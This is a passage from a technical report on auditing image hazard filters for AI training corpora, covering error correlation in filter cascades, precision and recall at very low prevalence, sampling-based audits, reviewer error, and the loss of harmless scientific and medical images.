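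This is also why the recall formula uses each stage's recall on the items it receives. If the two models make identical errors, the second catches all 90 of the pictures the first escalates, so r₂ is 100%. Multiplying the models' separate recalls gives 81%, which is correct only if their errors are independent.

SafeLens's two stages are likely to share errors. They use the same VLM and the same sampled frames, so both miss any step that falls between those frames. The slow stage also receives the probe's probabilities. Without captions or probabilities, its accuracy on the unseen clips was 69.7%, and adding the probabilities alone raised it to 75.4%. In one published example, the slow stage classified a misleading video as safe until it received the probe's score, which favoured misinformation by 0.641 to 0.358. A wrong score could presumably turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.

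A cascade for weapons-relevant images could have the same problem. Many VLMs process pictures through a CLIP-style encoder, so the guard model may misclassify the same lookalike diagrams that the first stage does. Two models trained on labels from the same large model may also repeat its mistakes.

OCR followed by a text classifier is a more promising complement to a guard model, because it relies on the text in an image and misses different images than the guard model does. A developer could remove an image if either method flags it, and could keep costs down by using a CLIP-style model first to select which images both methods check. That first stage would still need a separate prompt for scanned pages.

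Before paying for a full run, developers can test both models on the same labelled set of harmless stand-ins and count the pictures that both miss. If each model misses 10 of 100 wheel-building pictures and their errors are independent, they would have about one miss in common. If they have eight in common, the developer should replace one of the models, because the second would catch only two of the ten pictures that the first misses.

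## Measuring errors when hazardous items are extremely rare

A developer who has chosen a filter still needs to know how often it will be wrong on the real corpus. Test results don't carry over directly, because hazardous items are common in a test set and very rare in the corpus. As a result, most of what the filter flags in the corpus is harmless, and the hazardous items it misses are very hard to find.

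### How prevalence limits precision

Suppose a corpus has N images and a share p of them is hazardous. A filter with recall r correctly flags rpN images. If its false positive rate is f, it also flags f(1 − p)N harmless ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

In an illustrative corpus of ten billion images, one in a million of which is hazardous, a filter with 90% recall catches 9,000 of the 10,000 hazardous images. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also removes about 100 million harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.009%.

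For a precision of 50%, the filter must flag as many hazardous images as harmless ones. That requires f = rp / (1 − p), or about 9 false positives in every ten million harmless images:

| False positive rate | Harmless images removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 10 million | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 8% |
| 0.00009% | 9,000 | 50% |

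Social media platforms reach high precision because the violations they look for are much more common. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of the content posted in a quarter. About 91% of its removals on Facebook were correct, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). In the illustrative corpus, a filter with a 0.1% false positive rate would have a precision of 0.09%.

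Low precision may be acceptable if the filter removes images automatically. Losing 100 million harmless images shrinks the corpus by 1%, though the loss is more serious if they all come from one subject. But specialists could not check the flagged images by hand, because they would have to view about 11,000 of them for each hazardous one.

When hazardous images are extremely rare, a filter's false positive rate is nearly the same as the share of a random sample that it flags, so measuring it requires no labeling.

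### Why balanced test sets hide the problem

Developers usually test filters on sets with similar numbers of harmful and harmless items. If a test set has 1,000 of each, the filter in the example flags 900 hazardous images and 10 harmless ones. Its accuracy is 94.5% and its precision is 98.9%, compared with a precision of 0.009% on the corpus. The published F1 scores of image guard models have the same weakness, since their test sets contain a much larger share of unsafe pictures than a web corpus does.

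Cao and colleagues started from a benchmark of 997 unsafe and 600 harmless video streams. Human reviewers found that 96.1% of the automatic "harmful" labels were correct. But the labelling system flagged 2.7% of ordinary footage, so if only one item in a million were harmful, nearly all its flags would be wrong.

A small test set also cannot show that a false positive rate is low enough. A filter that flags none of 1,000 harmless images could still have a false positive rate of 0.3%, and at that rate it would remove 30 million images from the illustrative corpus.

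Reweighting the test set can correct the precision measured on it. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) does this for a benchmark of financial transactions used to test money-laundering detection. It keeps every illicit transaction but only a sample of the legitimate ones, favouring those that classifiers find hard to judge, and weights each legitimate transaction by the number it represents. With two legitimate transactions for each illicit one, the weighted precision, recall and F1 differed from those on the full data by at most 5 percentage points on average. This works because every illicit transaction in the full benchmark is labelled, whereas a developer doesn't have labels for every hazardous item in a web corpus.

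### Why recall is harder to measure

In the illustrative corpus, the filter misses 1,000 hazardous images among the 9.9 billion it keeps, so a random sample of kept images would contain about one missed image per 9.9 million.

Even for common harms, a random sample yields few positives. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the social network Bluesky labels harmful posts. Annotators agreed that 83.7% of 1,000 posts Bluesky had labelled were harmful. They also read 1,000 random posts and judged 27 harmful, of which Bluesky had labelled only 6. That is a recall of 22%, but with so few positives the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 41%. If only one post in a million were harmful, annotators would have to read about 27 million posts to find 27.

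Platforms therefore often report how much harmful content remains visible instead of recall. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) explains that the company's proactive rate leaves out what its systems miss. This rate, the share of removed content that Meta finds before anyone reports it, was above 97%. Meta estimates the prevalence of violating content by having reviewers judge a sample of views. When violations are very rare, the sample contains too few to estimate prevalence, so Meta publishes only an upper limit. Its example limit for terrorist propaganda is 0.04% of views, 400 times the prevalence assumed for the illustrative corpus.

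The **rule of three** gives such limits for a sample with no hits. If a share q of the kept images is hazardous, the probability that n random images include none is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn)

This probability falls to 5% when qn is about 3. A developer who reviews n images and finds no hazardous one can therefore say with 95% confidence that q is below 3/n. Showing that the missed share is below one in a million takes about 3 million images. At 30 seconds per image, the review takes 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work.

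Even this review would reveal little about the filter in the example. One in a million of the kept images is 9,900, so the filter's recall could still be as low as 9,000 / (9,000 + 9,900), or 48%. Showing a recall of at least 90% would require reviewing about 30 million kept images and finding none that are hazardous. A filter with exactly 90% recall would nearly always fail this test, because a sample of that size would contain about three hazardous images.

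### The discard pile in legal document review

Lawyers have a similar problem when they must hand over relevant documents in a lawsuit. They often use software to sort the documents, then read a random sample of those it rejected, known as the null set. This check is called an **elusion test**. A ruling in Deal Genius v. O2COOL, published by FindLaw, describes an order that required such a test. Deal Genius had to hand over any relevant documents it found and disclose the sizes of the null set and the sample.

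EDRM's *A Request for "Three-Strata Validation" Was Denied* (2026) describes a case in which the two sides agreed on an elusion test, but the plaintiffs were denied their request to also sample the documents marked relevant and those left out before review began. DLA Piper (2026) reports a decision that treats review by generative AI as a form of the older software-assisted review. It indicates that a party need not disclose detailed performance figures unless the other side shows a specific deficiency.

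A low elusion rate is weak evidence when relevant items are rare. A filter that flagged nothing in the illustrative corpus would have an elusion rate of only one in a million, with a recall of zero. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already read and classified. Recall can then be estimated from both sides of the filter:

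recall = N₁q₁ / (N₁q₁ + N₀q₀)

Here N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of flagged and kept items, and q₁ and q₀ are the hazardous shares that reviewers found in a sample of each. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) notes that this estimate is biased because it is a function of a ratio. It can also be badly misleading when hazardous items are rare. If the sample of kept items contains no hazardous ones, q₀ is 0 and the formula gives a recall of 100%, even if the classifier missed some.

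### Sampling by classifier score

Reviewers find more hazardous images if they look mostly where a classifier gives high scores. In **stratified sampling**, the developer divides the corpus into score ranges, called strata, and reviews a random sample from each. The estimated number of hazardous images is the sum over strata of

(images in the stratum) × (hits in its sample) / (images reviewed)

Suppose a developer has a million pictures and wants to know how many of those showing how to build a bicycle wheel a filter catches. The filter flags pictures that score 0.5 or more:

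| Score | Pictures | Reviewed | Wheel-building pictures found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 10,000 | 500 | 45 | 900 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 40,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 160 |
| Below 0.1 | 950,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 900 / 1,060, or 85%. But by the rule of three, the lowest stratum could contain up to 2,850 wheel-building pictures, which would reduce recall to 23%. The method assumes that few hazardous images have low scores. If that is wrong, the estimate is still correct on average, but a single audit will probably find no hits in the lowest stratum and overestimate recall.

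YouTube uses this design to estimate the share of its views that go to videos that break its rules. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review that Google paid for, describes four strata based on classifier score and a fifth for videos without a score. YouTube adjusts the sample sizes every day, based on the violation rates of the previous 90 days. In Barnett's hypothetical example, 0.2% of views are violations and reviewers check 4,000 views. The highest-risk stratum has 1% of the views but gets 6.4% of the sample. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 2,900 more reviews to be as precise. This gain is useful but far too small for a prevalence of one in a million. Barnett did not assess the quality of the reviewers' decisions.

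For each of 336 posts that Bluesky's automated system had labelled, Singh and colleagues found the most similar unlabelled post in a pool of 40 million. They judged 36 of these to be harmful posts that the system had missed. In 22 cases, a relevant score was close to the threshold. In the other 14, the image fell into visual categories that Bluesky's rules ignore, so sampling just below the threshold would not have found them. The search looked only for posts similar to labelled ones, so 36 is a lower bound on the number of misses.

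**Importance sampling** gives every image its own probability of selection, usually higher for higher scores, and then corrects for it. If reviewers judge m randomly drawn images, the estimated number of hazardous images is

(1/m) × Σ yᵢ / qᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if image i is hazardous and 0 otherwise, and qᵢ is the probability of selecting it on each draw. An image that was unlikely to be selected counts for more.

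Suppose the developer in the wheel-building example makes 1,000 draws, half from the 10,000 flagged pictures and half from the other 990,000. Each flagged picture has a 1/20,000 chance of being picked on each draw, so each hit among them counts for 20 pictures, and 45 hits give an estimate of 900. Each of the other pictures has a 1/1,980,000 chance, so a hit among them counts for 1,980. If reviewers find no hits outside the flagged pictures, the estimated recall is 100%. If they find one, the estimate falls to 900 out of 2,880, or 31%.

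*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found this instability when estimating how often language models fail at coding tasks. When the samples covered the failures poorly, importance sampling gave estimates far below the true count, or far above it if a single rare failure appeared in the sample. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) warns that a scorer may rate a whole group of positives low. Its sampling method therefore reserves part of the selection probability for uniform random draws, so that no item's chance of selection is close to zero. This limits the weight of any one hit, but many draws then go to ordinary images.

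Pinterest has used importance sampling daily for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes the method, which selects items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation where 0.5% of items were violations, it narrowed the 95% confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the scores to the fourth power, which favored high-scoring items more strongly, increased the share of violations in the sample to 20%. But the interval became 2.9 times wider than with the ordinary scores, because a few items with very large weights determined each estimate. A corpus developer should weight images equally instead of by views, since a model can learn as much from an obscure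 diagram as from a popular one.

Some legal review software estimates recall without sampling by adding up the classifier's own probabilities. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes one such estimate, which divides the sum for the reviewed documents by the sum for all documents. This method assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that one in ten documents with a probability of 0.1 is relevant. In the illustrative corpus, overestimating the probability for each kept image by one in a million would add 9,900 nonexistent misses to the 1,000 real ones.

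### Comparing the finds of two filters

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and counting how many tagged animals appear in a second catch. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the reasoning behind this method, **capture-recapture**. If the first catch has n₁ animals, the second n₂, and n₁₂ appear in both, the population is about

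N ≈ n₁n₂ / n₁₂

Capture-recapture can estimate the total number of hazardous images by treating the images each of two filters finds as a catch. Suppose a guard model finds 60 wheel-building pictures, OCR followed by a text classifier finds 50, and 30 of the pictures are found by both. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together the filters found 80 different pictures, so their estimated joint recall is 80%.

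The method assumes that the filters make independent errors and that every picture is equally easy to find. If the corpus contained another 100 wheel-building pictures that neither filter could recognise, such as blurred drawings without labels, the estimate would still be 100, but the true joint recall would be 40%. If the filters tend to find different kinds of picture, the method overestimates the total. An overlap of 15 instead of 30 would raise the estimate to 200, even if the two filters together had found nearly everything.

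*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) compares the method with other ways of estimating defect rates when two inspectors check the same items. Inspectors' reports of defects are usually correct, but most images that a hazard filter flags are harmless. Someone has to remove these false positives before counting the overlap, so the method is practical only at thresholds high enough that few images are flagged.

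A simpler practice is to treat everything that any filter finds as the full set of positives, but this overstates recall whenever every filter misses the same positives. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) shows this risk in a literature search. All four of its original screening workflows excluded the same 209 records (18.5%), so nobody checked their full texts. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them, and two of the 13 would have deserved a full check.

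### Planting test items

A developer can also mix items with known labels into the corpus and count how many the filter flags. If it flags 180 of 200 planted wheel-building pictures, its recall on them is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. The developer doesn't have to search the corpus for hazardous items, and the test covers the entire pipeline, including the steps that decode and resize each image.

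Planted items have to resemble the real ones. Suppose half of the 200 pictures are clean diagrams, of which the filter catches 98%, and half are phone photographs, of which it catches 82%. If photographs make up 90% of the real wheel-building pictures in the corpus, the recall there is

0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 82% = 83.6%

Reweighting by format corrects such an imbalance only if the developer knows the real mix, and it can't correct for formats that nobody thought to plant. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) states this limit for software that checks clinical trial documents. Its best matching method found 99.3% of the inserted discrepancies, but the study calls this "within-library recall" because every discrepancy came from a type of rule already in the software. Anthropic's synthetic test documents for its text filter had a similar weakness.

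### When reviewers make more mistakes than there are positives

Even a perfect sample gives the wrong answer if reviewers often mislabel it. Let s be the share of hazardous images that reviewers recognise, and e the share of harmless images that they wrongly mark as hazardous. Dobi and colleagues give the prevalence that such reviewers will measure:

measured prevalence = sp + e(1 − p)

If 0.1% of items are violations and reviewers wrongly mark 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the violations they report are mistakes. In the illustrative corpus, the same reviewers checking a sample of 3 million kept images would wrongly mark about 3,000 as hazardous, although the sample would probably contain no hazardous images. The audit's estimate would be that the filter missed about 9.9 million hazardous images, when it missed 1,000.

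Real reviewers may be less consistent than this. Singh and colleagues' two main annotators disagreed on whether a post was harmful in 173 of 2,000 cases (almost 9%).

If the developer knows s and e, the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true prevalence:

p = (measured prevalence − e) / (s − e)

When hazardous items are very rare, correcting the measured prevalence for classifier errors requires an extremely accurate estimate of the false positive rate. Suppose one image in a million is hazardous, and the classifier flags 90% of hazardous images and 0.1% of harmless ones. The measured prevalence is then 0.10009%. If the developer estimates the false positive rate as 0.099%, the corrected prevalence is about 12 in a million. If the estimate is 0.101%, the corrected prevalence is negative. Measuring the false positive rate with a standard error of one in a million would take about a billion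 harmless images.

Newer estimators combine a small set of expert labels with many labels from a model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses them to estimate how often a language model fails, accounting for the labelling model's true and false positive rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares several such estimators in simulations, but only for prevalences between 10% and 90%, with 20 to 200 expert labels. At a prevalence of one in a million, 200 randomly chosen images would almost never include a hazardous one, so the expert labels would contain no information about how many the model misses.

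Reviewing every hit again takes less work and removes most false positives. A second reviewer with the same error rate and independent mistakes would reduce 3,000 false hits to about three, and a third would probably remove those. This adds only about 3,000 reviews to the original 3 million. But reviewers may all mistake the same harmless textbook figure for a hazardous one, so specialists should make the last check. Missed hazardous images are a smaller problem. If reviewers recognise only 80% of hazardous images, the rule of three requires 3.75 million images instead of 3 million.

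The measured rate can also change because the reviewers or the rules changed, even if the corpus did not. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to better reviewer training and new review procedures. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised YouTube's violation rate in 2025. A developer who compares audits over time should have the reviewers of the new sample also relabel part of the old one.

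Model labellers make large audits practical. The larger LlavaGuard model could label 3 million images in about 250 A100-hours. But if the labeller misses the same diagrams as the filter, the audit will not detect those misses. Pinterest's *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, a companion study from 2026, treats validated model labels as the truth and acknowledges that its comparisons cannot reveal errors the labels share with the scores under test. A developer can check for shared errors by taking harmless stand-ins that the filter is known to miss and adding them to the images the labeller reviews. If the labeller misses most of them too, its estimate of the filter's recall will be too high.

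## Useful scientific and medical images removed by mistake

Almost everything that a visual hazard filter flags in a web corpus is harmless, but the harmless images it flags tend to resemble the hazardous ones it targets. Most of the images removed by mistake would therefore come from chemistry, biology, medicine and military history, and some of these subjects already have few images.

### Harmless images that look hazardous

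Each kind of filter would probably make its own mistakes:

| Harmless material | Filter likely to flag it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory teaching videos | CLIP-style score | Glassware and gloves match a prompt about laboratories |
| Microscope images | Text filter on captions | Captions contain rare biological terms |
| Safety training | Image guard model | Gas masks and warning signs suggest a weapon |
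| Medical photographs | Nudity detector | Patients are often undressed |
| Textbook diagrams | Image guard model | Arrows and labels set out ordered steps |
| News and museum photographs | Weapon detector | The picture contains a weapon |

Some of these mistakes have been documented. Gas masks were the largest group of ImageNet pictures that Q16 flagged, and QwenGuard rated a picture of a museum revolver unsafe under a policy that permitted it.

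### Nudity filters and art

Artistic nudity is a well-measured case of harmless images that resemble a filter's target. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three public NSFW classifiers on two sets of art, all of which they counted as safe. One set held 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had censored, and the other held 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt. A third set held 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit, which the classifiers should flag. The team also tried CLIP, comparing each picture with ten short phrases, five for artistic nudity and five for pornography:

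| Classifier | Censored art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |
| CLIP with ten phrases | 15.3% | 2.1% | 82.8% |

Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble, flagged the least art of the three classifiers, but only because it is more permissive about nudity in general. CLIP separated art from pornography better than Private Detector did, but it missed 17% of the pornography, compared with 4% for NudeNet. That miss rate would probably be too high for a hazard filter.

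The censored works that all three classifiers flagged tended to show a body in the centre of the picture with few other objects around it. Clinical photographs often look like that too, so the classifiers would probably flag them as well, although the study did not include any.

The team then fine-tuned the three classifiers on most of the WikiArt and Reddit pictures. All three became more than 95% accurate on held-out pictures from those two sources, but they still flagged about 40% of the censored art. Private Detector had flagged only 21.5% of it before fine-tuning. Similarly, adding textbook diagrams to a hazard filter's harmless training examples might stop it from wrongly flagging other textbook diagrams, but not lecture slides or photographs of a whiteboard.

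Mistakes can also be concentrated in one person's work. All three classifiers flagged 11 of Zinaida Serebriakova's 53 paintings in the WikiArt set but only 3 of Amedeo Modigliani's 54. If a filter tends to wrongly flag the drawing style of one textbook series, a corpus could lose a large part of that series.

### What a quality filter had already removed

A corpus that passes through a hazard filter usually passes through other filters too. Many dataset builders first apply a CLIP-based quality filter, which keeps an image-text pair only if the two embeddings are similar enough. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited this step in *Who's in and who's out?*, using 12.8 million pairs from the DataComp pool. They kept the top 30% (3.84 million pairs), as is common practice, and compared pass rates between groups.

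English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed the filter. Since the filter keeps 30% overall, about 20% of captions in other languages must have passed, which raises the English share to about 57%. The filter also removed more from websites with non-Western country domains than from Western ones.

The team ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 images and analysed the roughly 11,000 that showed a single face. The software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the filter less often than captions with other identity terms. The team calls this pattern "exclusion amplification" because groups that were already scarce in the pool tended to lose a larger share of their images.

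These figures depend on software that guesses gender from faces, which makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. A low pass rate may also reflect poor captions on certain websites instead of a bias in CLIP, but the images are missing from the filtered dataset in either case. Many sexually explicit images passed both the NSFW filter and the quality filter, so a pipeline can remove too many images and still miss ones it should block.

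The audit didn't cover scientific images, but its results matter for them because losses from successive filters compound. Suppose a hazard filter wrongly removes 30% of chemistry diagrams, whatever the caption language. If the diagrams pass the quality filter at the average rates above, about 34% of those with English captions survive both filters, compared with 14% of the others. A developer could audit a hazard filter in the same way, by comparing pass rates across microscopy, X-rays, laboratory videos and museum photographs, and then across languages within each category.

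### Sensitive but harmless images in SingGuard-Bench

The benign images in SingGuard-Bench, Ant Group's test set, show whether a guard model can tell harmful content from legitimate medical, artistic and educational material. The precision and recall published in *SingGuard* imply how many of these images each model flagged:

| Model | Unsafe images caught | Benign images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50% | 3% |
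| SafeGuard-VL | 64% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 53% | 8% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 72% | 12% |
| SingGuard-2B | 92% | 12% |
| SingGuard-8B | 96% | 15% |
| LLaVAShield | 99% | 68% |

Every model that caught more than 90% of the unsafe images also flagged at least 12% of the benign ones. SingGuard-2B would remove about 1.2 million images from an archive of 10 million similar benign ones.

Ant Group gives no separate figures for medical or scientific images, so the rate for microscopy could be much lower or higher than 12%. Models checked the labels, apparently without specialists, so the figures are less reliable for technical diagrams than for paintings or surgical photographs.

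### Testing what the model lost

Pass rates count the missing images, but they don't show what a model fails to learn without them. Measuring that requires training matched models:

1. Run the filter on the corpus, then refill the filtered version with other images until it is as large as the original.
2. Make a third corpus by removing the same number of scientific and medical images at random and refilling it in the same way.
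3. Train the same model on each corpus, ideally several times, because two runs on identical data also give slightly different results.
4. Test every model on general photographs, scientific figures and medical images, and on the subject that the filter targets.

The third corpus helps to explain any loss. If the second and third models do equally badly on scientific figures, the cause is probably a shortage of scientific images, and adding different ones could fix it. If the second model does worse than the third, the filter has removed something that other scientific images don't supply.

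The tests need to be large. If two models each answer n questions and get a share a of them right, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly

√(2a(1 − a) / n)

With 1,000 questions and 60% correct answers, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is 2.2 percentage points, so the test would often miss a loss of less than about 4 points. Detecting a loss of one point would take about 19,000 questions. The actual number needed is somewhat lower because both models answer the same questions.

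A pilot on a harmless subject would be much cheaper. A developer could filter out pictures of building bicycle wheels, train small models, and test them on diagrams of brakes and gears. A large drop in performance on those diagrams would mean the filter also harms performance on related subjects.

No developer appears to have published such an experiment for a visual hazard filter. DataComp's developers trained models on differently filtered data, but they did so to find the filter that gave the best scores on tasks such as labelling ImageNet photographs. The two 2024 audits, of nudity classifiers and of CLIP filtering, measured only which images the filters flagged or dropped.

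### How far the text results carry over

The nearest evidence comes from EleutherAI, whose blocklist removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. Labels from Llama suggest that only 11% of the removed documents were hazardous, which would mean roughly 30 million were harmless.

Most of the documents that the filters removed from the final training mixture were scientific papers. Random samples include a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease and a study of blood cells in hepatitis B patients. The filters also removed a programmer's question about protecting software from copying and a French translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring. The classifier was trained only on English text, which may explain some of the mistakes on translations.

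Despite these losses, the average score on four tests of general ability was 56.05% for the unfiltered model, 55.53% for the strongly filtered one and 57.88% for the weakly filtered one. The half-point gap between the unfiltered and strongly filtered models means little, because scores on one of the four tests differed by nearly seven points among the filtered models. Anthropic's text filter also did not significantly reduce science performance at its best setting.

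There are two reasons to expect a larger loss from filtering images. First, EleutherAI's dedicated test of harmless biology covered high-school and college topics but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with the filter's target. Damage to harmless knowledge would probably be greatest in those two subjects, so the test could have missed it. Second, for its weak filter, the team kept the share of scientific text about the same by refilling the mixture with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared. A developer may not have enough spare scientific images to do that.

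Scientific images are a small part of a web corpus, so a filter can remove a large share of them while removing little of the corpus overall. Suppose a corpus of 10 billion images includes 10 million scientific ones, and a filter removes 10 million images, 3 million of them scientific. The filter has removed only 0.1% of the corpus but 30% of its scientific images. A test on everyday photographs would barely show this loss.

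Text is more repetitive than image data. A fact about a common disease appears in encyclopaedias, news reports and thousands of papers, so a model can learn it even if a filter removes half of them. Learning to read a particular kind of microscope image probably requires many examples of that kind, and a written description is a poor substitute. Removing useful images by mistake may therefore harm a model's ability to interpret images more than its factual knowledge, and only testing the model on images would detect this.

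### Options short of deletion

A developer could remove only the flagged part of an item, such as a 30-second step in a ten-minute laboratory video or one figure on a web page. This preserves most of the teaching material. In a video, the developer would have to cut the whole step and its narration, because cutting only the frames that score above the threshold would leave nearly identical frames behind. Even then, a model might infer the missing step from the others. Partial removal works better for a lecture that mentions a hazardous subject briefly than for a video devoted to it.

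Having people review each flagged image makes sense for sources that are valuable and small. Millions of flagged scientific images would be too many to review this way, so specialists would need to judge whole sources. They could look at a sample from each museum archive, textbook series or teaching channel and decide whether to restore everything the filter flagged there. If a source has mixed content, they could restore only the kinds of image that the sample showed to be harmless.

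Exempting trusted collections in advance takes even less work, but a source's reputation is a bad reason to exempt it. EleutherAI's examples of unwanted knowledge were papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, so exempting respected journals would let through much of what the filter is meant to catch. A better rule would depend on what the images can show. A hospital's archive of chest X-rays contains no step-by-step procedures, so exempting it would barely reduce recall. The same is true of a museum's photographs of finished weapons, but not of its technical drawings.

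Developers could also use the flagged data to train a restricted model for vetted researchers, but that would require a second training run and strict control over who uses the model. EleutherAI suggests a cheaper option for companies that keep their weights private. They could train one filtered model, store dual-use material in a searchable database, and give the model access to it only when it is helping trusted users. This relies on the filtered models' ability to use text supplied in the prompt.

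Nobody has shown that a model can make up for images removed from its training data by retrieving them from a database. A model that has seen few diagrams of a certain kind may not be able to read one that the database supplies. The database would also be an attractive target for thieves, and EleutherAI chose not to release the documents that its filter had removed. Keeping the images in a separate database offers no protection for an open-weight model, because users can connect the model to a database of their own.

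### How much over-filtering to accept

The main argument for over-filtering is that a developer can restore a harmless image in the next training run, but nobody can recall copies of a published model trained on a hazardous one. For this reason, EleutherAI deliberately over-filtered to keep the number of missed documents low, and the measured loss of general ability was small. Over-filtering also takes less specialist time than distinguishing hazardous diagrams from textbook figures.

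The harm from mistaken removals falls on a few subjects, and within them perhaps on languages and countries that are already scarce in the data. Doctors, students and safety trainers would get a worse model, even though its average benchmark score looked unchanged. Removing images may also bring little benefit if the same procedure remains in the corpus as text. For example, deleting a harmless microscope image because its caption resembles a hazardous paper does not remove hazardous text that the text filter missed.

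Over-filtering is easiest to justify for an open-weight model whose developer has already filtered the training text well, and for narrow subjects in which pictures can show a whole procedure. It is much harder to justify for X-rays, clinical photographs and museum displays, which rarely teach anyone to make a weapon. A company that hosts its own model has other safeguards, so it can keep more of the doubtful images.
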